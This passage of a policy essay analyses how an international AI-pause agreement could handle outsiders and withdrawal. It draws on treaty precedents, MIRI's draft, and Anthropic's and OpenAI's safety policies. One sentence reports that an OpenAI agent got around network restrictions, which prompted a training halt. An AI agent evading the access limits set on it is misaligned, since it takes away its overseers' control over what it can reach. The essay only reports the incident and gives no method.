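The willing countries could pause at once and set a date on which the pause lapses if the others have not joined. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried this with nuclear testing in 1985. He stopped Soviet tests on 6 August, initially until the end of the year, and offered to extend the pause if the United States stopped too. The United States declined. Gorbachev extended the pause several times anyway, then resumed testing in February 1987. The United States had gained about 18 months in which it kept testing while the Soviet Union did not.

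How long an AI version could last depends on how far behind the outsider is. Suppose it is 24 months behind and advances at the pace the leaders used to. Its lag shrinks by a month for every month of the pause, and by six more if the parties need that long to restart their laboratories. A pause that lapses after 12 months leaves the parties six months ahead, and one that lapses after 18 months leaves them with no lead. If the outsider is China, which Finke puts about seven months behind the United States, the pause could last at most one month. A lapse date is therefore usable when the outsider is far behind, but it is nearly useless between the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most.

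A government that prefers a general pause to a general race has a reason to join before the deadline, but one that wants to race from a better position will wait until the pause lapses. Even a government that means to join does best by signing on the last day, because it keeps whatever it has trained in the meantime.

Older agreements reduced this last temptation by setting a cutoff date in the past. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1967, so a later test could not earn that status. An AI agreement could likewise base each country's chip allowance on what it owned before negotiations began. It would be harder to cancel the benefit of a newly trained model, since its owner could hide a copy.

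### A cap that rises with the outsiders

The parties could also keep the pause and loosen it as outsiders advance, for example by setting the cap at ten times the largest training run outside the agreement. An outsider could then use a delay in joining to grow, but could not overtake the parties through scale alone. The inspectors would also stay in place, whereas they might have to leave if a worried party withdrew.

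However, the outsider would control how fast the cap rose. If the outsider's largest training run grew as fast as frontier runs used to, MIRI's cap would return to the 2025 frontier in about four years, and the parties would have delayed the race without stopping it.

Parties and outsiders could also manipulate the rule. Governments would have to estimate the size of runs that no inspector had seen, so an outsider could exaggerate its own to look important. A party that wanted a higher cap could quietly help an outsider reach that level. MIRI already worries that members could move forbidden research to countries outside the agreement. Even without manipulation, an outsider with better methods could overtake the parties while using less computation.

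The MIRI draft allows its limits to be adjusted as technology changes, but this would probably tighten the limits rather than loosen them. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change key thresholds, but the change would need the Executive Council's approval to last more than 30 days. If outsiders found ways to train powerful models with less computation, the natural response under the draft would be to lower the cap and monitor smaller groups of chips.

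### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals is the best-known case of successful pressure on outsiders. Article 16 required at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. No particular state's ratification was essential, so no small country could block the treaty alone, and it came into force on schedule in January 1989. Cuts were measured against 1986 consumption, so nobody had a reason to increase output during the talks.

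Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from them. Amendments agreed that year also required parties to ban exports to non-parties from 1993. The restrictions later extended to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could be exempted if it submitted data showing that it complied with the limits and the parties agreed that it did, so the penalty depended more on conduct than on membership.

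A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could go on making ozone-depleting chemicals for itself, but it lost more suppliers and customers as more countries joined. South Korea, a large exporter of goods that used these chemicals, joined in 1992. Developing countries with low consumption could join and delay their cuts by ten years, and a fund created in 1990 helped pay for those cuts. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

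It is hard to say how much of this was due to the trade restrictions, because the money arrived at about the same time and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Outsiders probably responded to all three. That makes the precedent less promising for AI, because a country that gave up ozone-damaging chemicals could soon buy alternatives, while a country that gave up frontier development would have to settle for existing models.

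The protocol also shows a limit of trade bans. The parties considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An import ban on an outsider's AI services would face the same difficulty, because customs officers cannot tell whether an outsider's AI wrote a piece of software or designed a drug.

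### A coalition that does not include everyone

MIRI's coalition would combine such pressure with control over the hardware needed to build AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips in a couple of plants, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory these chips need. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore refuse to supply an outsider, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would also monitor their own data centres, which would stop outsiders from renting chips there for a forbidden training run.

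Under this plan, members would ban imports of AI services from non-members and restrict their access to the raw materials for making chips. They would forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Former AI developers would receive funded posts in safer fields, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire. Poorer countries that joined would get chips for running existing models and help with costs.

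MIRI expects the United States, China and other large economies to do most of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs the most. That makes it cheaper for small countries to join later, which gives them a reason to wait. Meanwhile, a country outside the agreement could attract researchers and sell AI products without paying the members' compliance costs. Companies in member countries might then lobby their governments to leave, so an outsider could weaken the coalition even if it never tried to build superintelligence.

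If an outsider did try, the members could take protective action against it under Article XII, by force if necessary. Under Article I, members would not have to act themselves, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others, as MIRI puts it. Outside emergencies, the acting state would have to try other measures first, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would publish what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

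Scher and colleagues acknowledge that agreements usually leave such threats unstated. They spell them out because they think explicit threats deter better and written conditions make abuse easier to identify.

### Objections to the coalition plan

Denying chips to outsiders raises few legal problems, since governments already restrict exports on security grounds. Using force against them raises more. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The members could promise each other not to treat a strike as aggression, but the country they bombed would keep its right to defend itself, and its allies could help it. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

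Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. These cases show that governments carry out such attacks, but not that the attacks are legal.

The risk of escalation depends on who the outsider is. Sabotaging a data centre in a small country without powerful allies might succeed without a war, but doing so in Russia or India, which have nuclear weapons, could start one. Article XII would let a single member act first and face review afterwards. Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, so a third country would have little reason to trust the review.

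MIRI concedes that the threat could fail. If other countries had their own hardware and doubted that they could stop an outsider's project, they might abandon the agreement and race too. Scher and colleagues describe a leader facing the same choice, who weighs the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement to build superintelligence. A government that expects to lose the race either way could choose to end the agreement and build.

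The plan also has to work technically for as long as the pause lasts. MIRI accepts that better methods could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take an outsider with few chips many years. By a rough calculation, it could take less time. A thousand H100 chips, worth about $30 million in 2025, can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at half their top speed. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 16 times as much. The outsider could match those runs with its thousand chips after about two and a half years of progress if methods became three times as efficient each year, or after nearly seven if they became 1.5 times as efficient each year.

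The slower rate may be more accurate for an isolated country with few chips for experiments. Matching a 2025 model is also not the same as building superintelligence. Still, the coalition would have to find a group of chips that fits in a modest building, and keep finding such groups as the dangerous size shrank. Force can make the search harder. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors lost track of its highly enriched uranium.

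As with withdrawal, the plan works only if the United States and China are both in the agreement, and using force against either would risk a nuclear war. The plan therefore addresses a third country that catches up, but it offers only persuasion if the United States or China keeps a pause from starting by refusing to join.

### Company policies with an exit for competitors

A company cannot embargo a rival that refuses to pause, so its own safety policy has to specify what it will do in that case. Two leading developers have included provisions about rivals' behaviour in their policies.

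Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. As PC Gamer quoted it, the original policy "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. This promise did not depend on what competitors did, though Anthropic could revise the policy. In earlier versions, the company warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause and added an appendix on competitors.

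Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version appears to be 3.4, effective 8 July, says it changed because if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. The appendix covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

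| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
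| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak | No specific commitment; Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" |

The last row is the case that matters for a pause, and Anthropic has the most freedom in it. It resembles the list in the test-ban treaty because one careless competitor is enough to prevent the commitment in the second row from applying. The first commitment ends when Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, and nobody else has to confirm its judgment.

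*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes another argument for the change: the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Any agreement that relies on companies to report on their own models would have the same problem. But the new policy gives Anthropic a similar reason to doubt that it is ahead of its competitors.

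OpenAI's rule starts from the opposite default. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" model, it must do so during development as well. These duties apply whatever competitors do, but OpenAI can loosen them. If a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote in April 2025. It would first have to do four things:

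1. Confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed.
2. Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism. The third condition looks demanding but may become easier to meet as the industry becomes less safe. Once a rival's dangerous model is available to everyone, a second one adds less risk, so OpenAI could more easily conclude that loosening its own rules would change little. The public acknowledgement is an advantage over Anthropic's appendix because competitors and governments would at least know that OpenAI had used the provision.

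The provision became more important in September 2026, when OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity. It may change soon, because OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework and linked to its April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and none seems to have appeared since, so the 2025 wording is probably still current.

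Companies sometimes stop without waiting for rivals. After one of its agents got around network restrictions, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported. A company loses little of its lead by halting for under two weeks to fix a fault. OpenAI has not promised to accept a longer halt while a less careful rival catches up.

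## How easy leaving should be

Leaving an agreement is easy if a party can give short notice, meet few conditions and face no penalty, and hard if it must wait a long time, pass a demanding test or give up something valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own safety policies and can rewrite them whenever they choose. A state that left MIRI's proposed agreement would have to wait a year and give up its chip clusters. Governments negotiating a pause would have to settle somewhere between these two extremes.

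### The case for an easy exit

The argument for an easy exit rests on three premises:

1. Judgements about AI change quickly, so a government cannot know today what it will want in three years.
2. Governments avoid commitments that they cannot leave.
3. A modest pause that the leading countries join does more good than a strict one that they refuse.

Judgements about AI change quickly. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause less than three years after publishing it. But this can also be a reason to make leaving hard. A government that takes the danger seriously may worry that its successor will not, and a pause that the successor could easily leave would not solve that problem. The parties can also respond to new evidence by changing the cap instead of leaving, but only if their views change together. If Washington came to think the danger exaggerated and Beijing did not, the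 MIRI draft would let Beijing veto any change to the cap, and Washington would want to leave.

The second premise has support from legal scholarship. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. A state that can leave if the agreement turns out badly is more willing to join, and may accept stricter obligations. Most treaties include such a clause. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) describes a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations. The average agreement had a withdrawal clause, and the typical one had a fixed term.

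Governments usually choose treaties with withdrawal clauses, but they sometimes join treaties without one. The UN Charter and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights have no withdrawal clause, yet nearly every state has joined the Charter and more than 170 have joined the covenant. But a government may accept the covenant because it expects few consequences for breaking it. A compute cap with foreign inspectors would be a much heavier commitment.

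Omitting an exit clause may not stop states from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the 1950s, although neither organisation's founding treaty allowed it. All four rejoined within a few years, and the organisations treated them as members that had temporarily stopped taking part. Helfer therefore suggests that prohibiting withdrawal may be a poor way to promote cooperation. But a few years' absence from an AI pause would do more damage, because the state could return with models that the others had agreed not to build.

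The third premise depends on a modest pause being better than none. It might not be if outsiders used the pause to catch up, or if chips and methods accumulated during it and the limits then ended all at once. Easy exit terms can also attract the wrong members. Helfer points out that strict exit terms help keep out states that are not serious about complying. If the United States and China both signed because each expected to leave within a year or two, their signatures would be little evidence of how long the restraint would last.

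### The case for a hard exit

Advocates of a hard exit are more concerned with what happens after the parties sign. A pause works only while each side expects the other to keep to it. If leaving is easy, each side has less reason to expect this and more reason to prepare to race. When one side notices the other preparing, it prepares too.

Each step of this argument is open to question. With the payoffs used earlier for sunset clauses, a government does at least as well by complying if it expects one more year of restraint after the current one, so the parties do not need to expect the pause to last for decades. But this assumes that inspectors catch cheating within a year and that a head start brings no lasting advantage.

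It is also unclear how much an easy exit lowers expectations. The ABM and INF treaties let either side leave on six months' notice, and each lasted about 30 years. New START, which had a fixed end date, lapsed on the last day its terms allowed. An agreement with an easy exit can thus last a long time, but probably only while the parties see little to gain by leaving. The United States left both treaties once it wanted the weapons they prohibited, and the gains from racing in AI may look large from the first day.

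An easy exit can also make cheating less attractive. Helfer emphasises that withdrawal is public and lawful, whereas a state can often break a treaty in secret. A government that can leave in four months has less reason to build a hidden data centre, and if it does leave, the other parties get a warning. An easy exit may therefore shorten the pause but make it safer for the parties that stay.

Preparation is the most plausible of the three steps. States that fear their partners will quit have less incentive to invest in complying, according to Helfer. In an AI pause, laboratories might keep their training teams together instead of moving people to safety research, and governments might stockpile chips. But parties prepare under strict terms too, as Japan did when it designed the *Yamato* while the naval treaty was in force. The ability to restart quickly also protects a party whose rival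 leaves, as in the notice-period example.

In the assurance game described earlier, each side prefers a joint pause but fears being the only one to stop. With the same scores as before, each side prefers to pause if it thinks the other side is more than 50 percent likely to pause. Now suppose that an easy exit lets a party quickly leave a one-sided pause, so that pausing alone brings 0.5 instead of 0. If the other side pauses with probability *p*, pausing brings 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) and racing still brings *p* + 1, so pausing is better whenever *p* is above one third.

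Suppose also that the easy exit makes each side less confident in the other, lowering *p* from 60 percent to 45 percent. Both would still pause, because 45 percent is above the new threshold. If *p* fell to 30 percent, both would race. An easy exit therefore helps only if the smaller loss from pausing alone outweighs the drop in trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone brings 5, the same change would not make pausing the better choice at any value of *p*.

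### What the research on treaties shows

Helfer also counted treaty withdrawals, using records from the United Nations, the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and other sources. Between 1945 and 2004, he found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Only 191 (3.5 percent) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded after 1945 had a member withdraw.

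States rarely leave, but this does not show that an easy exit is harmless. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, exits were no more than 1.3 percent of all ratifications up to that point. If each party to a US–China pause had a 1 percent chance of leaving every five years, the chance of either leaving within ten years would be about 4 percent, which is not a credible estimate.

Helfer's count of treaty exits leaves out two-party treaties, which states leave much more often. It also leaves out threats to leave and notices that states revoked before they took effect, which on one reading of the law include North Korea's in 1993. But many of the exits he counted were administrative, as when some governments automatically left an old labour convention by ratifying its replacement. Most importantly for an AI pause, few of these treaties asked a great power to give up a technology that it badly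 wanted.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied how withdrawal clauses differ across the 86 agreements that Finke used to judge his four-month notice period. Peacock et al. (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, cite Koremenos and Nau for the theory that long notice periods discourage free-riding, or benefiting from other states' restraint without contributing to it.

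*Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports that Koremenos's later work found a matching pattern in practice. Treaties tend to have longer notice periods where the parties are tempted to cheat, and longer waiting periods, during which nobody may give notice, where a government may be unable to keep its own promise later. An AI pause would have both problems, so drafters who followed the pattern would include both a notice period and a waiting period. But the pattern doesn't show whether negotiators' choices work.

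Under the Paris climate agreement, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal in the first three years after the agreement comes into force for it, and then has to wait another year after giving notice. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it did not take effect until November 2020. Because of the delay, the United States spent only about 15 weeks outside the agreement before the next president rejoined, but the delay did not make the Trump administration pursue the country's emissions target in the meantime. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year period had long expired, so the second withdrawal took one year.

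In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modelled how large the penalty should be for using an escape clause, which lets a country suspend a trade commitment without breaking or leaving the agreement. In their model, two countries bargain over the penalty, then set trade barriers over many rounds, while unpredictable political pressure at home sometimes pushes each towards protectionism. Countries reach agreements more easily with such a clause, and the agreements last longer. If the penalty is too low, countries use the clause constantly and cooperation achieves little, but if it is too high, a country under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether.

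That finding partly carries over to AI, where it supports Finke's argument that governments are more likely to violate a pause if the terms leave them too little freedom. But in the trade model, the country pays its penalty, removes the barrier in the next round and returns to cooperation. A country that escaped a pause for a single training run would still have the model when it returned. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms-control agreements, such as SALT, have no escape clause.

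*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the depth of cooperation affects how likely a country is to leave, and the possibility of exit makes it best for countries to cooperate less from the start. This seems to conflict with Helfer's point that an exit clause lets states accept stricter obligations. But both effects can occur, because a state will commit to more if it can leave and to less if it fears that others will. The fear of others leaving would probably have the stronger effect in an AI pause, because a rival's exit could do lasting harm. That would favour a higher cap than safety alone would suggest, since the parties would have less to gain by leaving.

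There have been far fewer exits from arms-control treaties than from human-rights treaties, but they are a better guide to AI pauses. If one state leaves a torture convention, its own residents lose protection, but the other members are no worse off for continuing to obey. In an AI pause, each party benefits much less from its own restraint once a rival has abandoned the pause.

### Whether one exit brings others

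In a pause with more than two parties, it matters whether one party's exit leads others to leave. In other treaties, it often has not. Finke notes that no other country used the Paris Agreement's withdrawal clause after the United States did. In 2017, African leaders were planning a mass withdrawal from the International Criminal Court. South Africa and the Gambia gave notice but reversed their decisions, and by the time of Helfer's survey only Burundi had left.

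The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, came into force in 1999. A party can leave on six months' notice if it gives "a full explanation" of its reasons, which don't need anyone else's approval. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister made a similar recommendation in April. All five countries gave notice that summer.

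| Country | Notice | Notice period ended | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war against Ukraine |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | A worse security environment, linked to Russia's invasion |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Russia's war against Ukraine |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty were the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Four of the five countries acted together, and all five are NATO members that border Russia, which never joined the treaty. Because they shared this threat, they might well have left even if their neighbours had stayed, so the withdrawals don't show that one departure set off the rest. The joint announcement probably made leaving easier, because no government had to face the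 criticism alone. The withdrawals reduced the number of parties from 166 to 161, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined that same year.

An AI pause might likewise lose groups of allies that share a rival. If Russia stayed outside a pause and advanced quickly, its European neighbours might leave together even if the United States and China were complying. Withdrawals with a common cause are easier to plan for than withdrawals in which members copy each other. Negotiators could identify the countries most exposed to a particular outsider and offer them protection, such as a promise that stronger members would respond to that outsider.

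The landmine withdrawals also show a cost of barring states from leaving during a war. Like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Ottawa Convention keeps a state bound while it is at war, so Ukraine could not leave. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention instead, and the other parties rejected this at their meeting in December. ICDS's *Legality and Reality* (2026), a brief from an Estonian research centre, argues that the five neighbours wanted to leave while they still lawfully could. The wartime rule may have encouraged them to leave earlier. A similar rule in an AI pause agreement could lead a government to leave at the first signs of a crisis, when the other parties most need it to stay.

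The notice period gave the remaining members little chance to change anyone's mind. They expressed "regret" in their final report but could not remove the Russian threat. Meanwhile, Lithuania prepared for official talks on buying or making mines as soon as its withdrawal took effect, according to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

### Joining against lasting

An easy exit makes governments more likely to join, but a hard exit may make the pause last longer. A simple way to compare them is by expected years of restraint, which is the chance that the leading countries join multiplied by the number of years the pause would then last. Suppose a pause with an easy exit has a 60 percent chance of starting and would last three years, while one with a hard exit has a 20 percent chance and would last ten. The expected restraint is 1.8 years with the easy exit and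 2 years with the hard one. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the order.

| Assumption | Easy exit | Hard exit | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | Hard |
| Hard terms have a 17% chance instead of 20% | 1.8 | 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 | Easy |
| The easy pause lasts six months longer | 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1 | 2.0 | Easy |
| A great power leaves the hard pause after eight years anyway | 1.8 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | Easy |
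| Each year is worth 20% less than the one before | 0.6 × 2.44 = 1.46 | 0.2 × 4.46 = 0.89 | Easy |
| The first two years achieve nothing | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | Hard |

With these durations, the hard exit gives more expected years of pause only if its chance of starting is more than 30 percent of the easy one's. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a few percentage points, so the calculation cannot show which exit is better. The last two rows matter more, because they depend on what the pause is for. If its main purpose is to let governments set up inspections and agree on safety tests, the first years are the most valuable and an easy exit looks better. If researchers need five years to learn how to control advanced systems, a three-year pause may only delay the danger.

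Negotiators could also propose the hard terms first and offer the easy ones if the hard ones are refused. If every government willing to accept the hard terms would also accept the easy ones, this approach gives a 20 percent chance of a ten-year pause and a further 40 percent chance of a three-year one. The expected length is 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 3, or 3.2 years, which is longer than either offer would give alone. But a government that expects an easier offer has a reason to refuse the first one. The talks would also take longer, and both sides could keep training in the meantime.

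Starting with easy terms and tightening them later avoids this problem. If a three-year pause had a 20 percent chance of becoming a ten-year one, the expected total would be 0.6 × (3 + 0.2 × 7), or about 2.6 years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members did something similar when they made the treaty permanent after its initial 25-year term, but they kept the withdrawal clause, so the treaty became no harder to leave.

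### Three designs in four cases

Averages don't show how a pause would end, so the table compares the MIRI draft, Finke's recommendation and an Iran-style snapback in four situations. It assumes a pause between the US and China. It also assumes that the snapback follows the same 65-day procedure as the Iran deal, and that a complaint under it releases the party that made it from the limits unless both parties vote to continue.

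| What happens | MIRI draft | Finke's recommendation | Iran-style snapback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new government leaves without alleging a breach | It claims a threat to its supreme interests, waits 12 months and gives up its chip clusters | It cites extraordinary events, waits four months and keeps its chips | The clause does not cover this; the other party can complain once the leaver stops complying |
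| Evidence of cheating is ambiguous | The accused can block a challenge inspection; the accuser may act if it has credible evidence | No special procedure; a worried party can leave after four months | One party's belief is enough to end the pause in 65 days |
| An outsider reaches the cap | The parties deny it chips and may use force; a party that prefers to race must first disarm | A party can leave in four months and race | No remedy, because neither party has cheated |
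| The term ends with no agreed conditions | There is no term, so the limits continue | The parties extend by two years or the limits lapse | The limits lapse on their set dates, and the right to complain may lapse sooner |

The snapback looks poor here partly because its drafters had in mind a violation that most governments could see. When the evidence is ambiguous, it gives the decision to the more suspicious party, or to the one that wants to leave. Finke's design has the clearest answer to an outsider, since he chose the notice period with that case in mind, but it lets a new government leave almost as easily as one facing a real emergency. The MIRI draft is the most likely to keep the limits in place when talks fail, as long as the great powers obey it. However, it has a serious weakness when the evidence is ambiguous, because an accuser whose inspection request is refused has few options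 between doing nothing and acting against a nuclear-armed rival.

Combining the designs could let governments avoid the longer waiting periods. If one agreement had MIRI's 12-month withdrawal, a four-month exit for threats from outsiders and a 65-day snapback, any government willing to allege cheating could be free of its obligations in 65 days.

### A different price for each reason

The middle position makes leaving easier or harder depending on the reason. The different notice periods discussed earlier would do this by varying the waiting time. An agreement can also require a departing party to give up benefits, return chips or accept continued inspection.

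Many investment treaties have "survival clauses" that protect existing foreign investments for ten to twenty years after a state leaves, as Helfer notes. An AI pause agreement could likewise require a departing state to admit inspectors for another year, while letting it keep its data centres. The other members would then know whether it had started a large training run. This is a much lighter demand than MIRI's duty to disarm, and a great power might conceivably agree to it.

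As with notice periods, governments could give whichever reason for leaving carries the smallest penalty. Trade law offers an example. A government can protect an industry under the ordinary escape clause, but it must then negotiate compensation with the exporting country or face retaliation. Or it can accuse the exporter of unfair pricing and impose a duty without compensating anyone. Rosendorff and Milner cite economists who regard these accusations as an easier substitute for the escape clause.

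A panel that checks the claims can reduce the problem, but only if a false claim leaves a government worse off than an honest exit. Suppose a government that has changed its mind must wait 12 months to leave, while the victim of a confirmed breach can leave at once. If the panel wrongly accepts one in four invented breaches, a government that invents one will wait nine months on average (0.75 × 12), so lying gets it out sooner. Adding four months to the wait after a rejected claim removes the advantage, because 0.75 × 16 is 12. If the panel wrongly accepts half of invented breaches, the extra wait has to be 12 months. Such a penalty would also discourage honest governments with weak evidence from making claims, which is a real drawback when cheating is hard to prove.

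Separate exit terms are easiest to set for claims about outsiders, because neither party has to admit wrongdoing and an outsider's data centre is hard to hide unless the cap is very low. They are harder to set for claims of cheating, and a party that changes its mind needs no evidence. Separate terms would therefore work best where the parties can check the facts, and would depend on goodwill elsewhere.

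A penalty for leaving also needs some means of enforcement. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, no authority forces a country to accept a penalty for using the escape clause. The country accepts it because it wants the others to trust it in the next round. A government leaving an AI pause for good may not care about the next round, though it could still suffer in other negotiations. Schmidt, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, found that after a state withdraws from a treaty, its fellow members ratify fewer agreements with it. That might restrain a middle-sized country, but it seems unlikely to stop a great power that expects to gain a decisive lead in AI.

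Drafters could require each party to place some of its chips in a third country when it joins. A party that left on the agreed terms would recover its chips, and one that did not would forfeit them. Under MIRI's Article XV, a government faces the heaviest demand when it is leaving and has the least reason to cooperate. A deposit would be due at signature, when the government wants the agreement most. But a deposit would also make governments less willing to join. In the starting example, a pause that is easy to leave lasts three years and has a 60 percent chance of starting. If a deposit cut that chance to 45 percent, it would be worthwhile only if it made the pause last at least four years.
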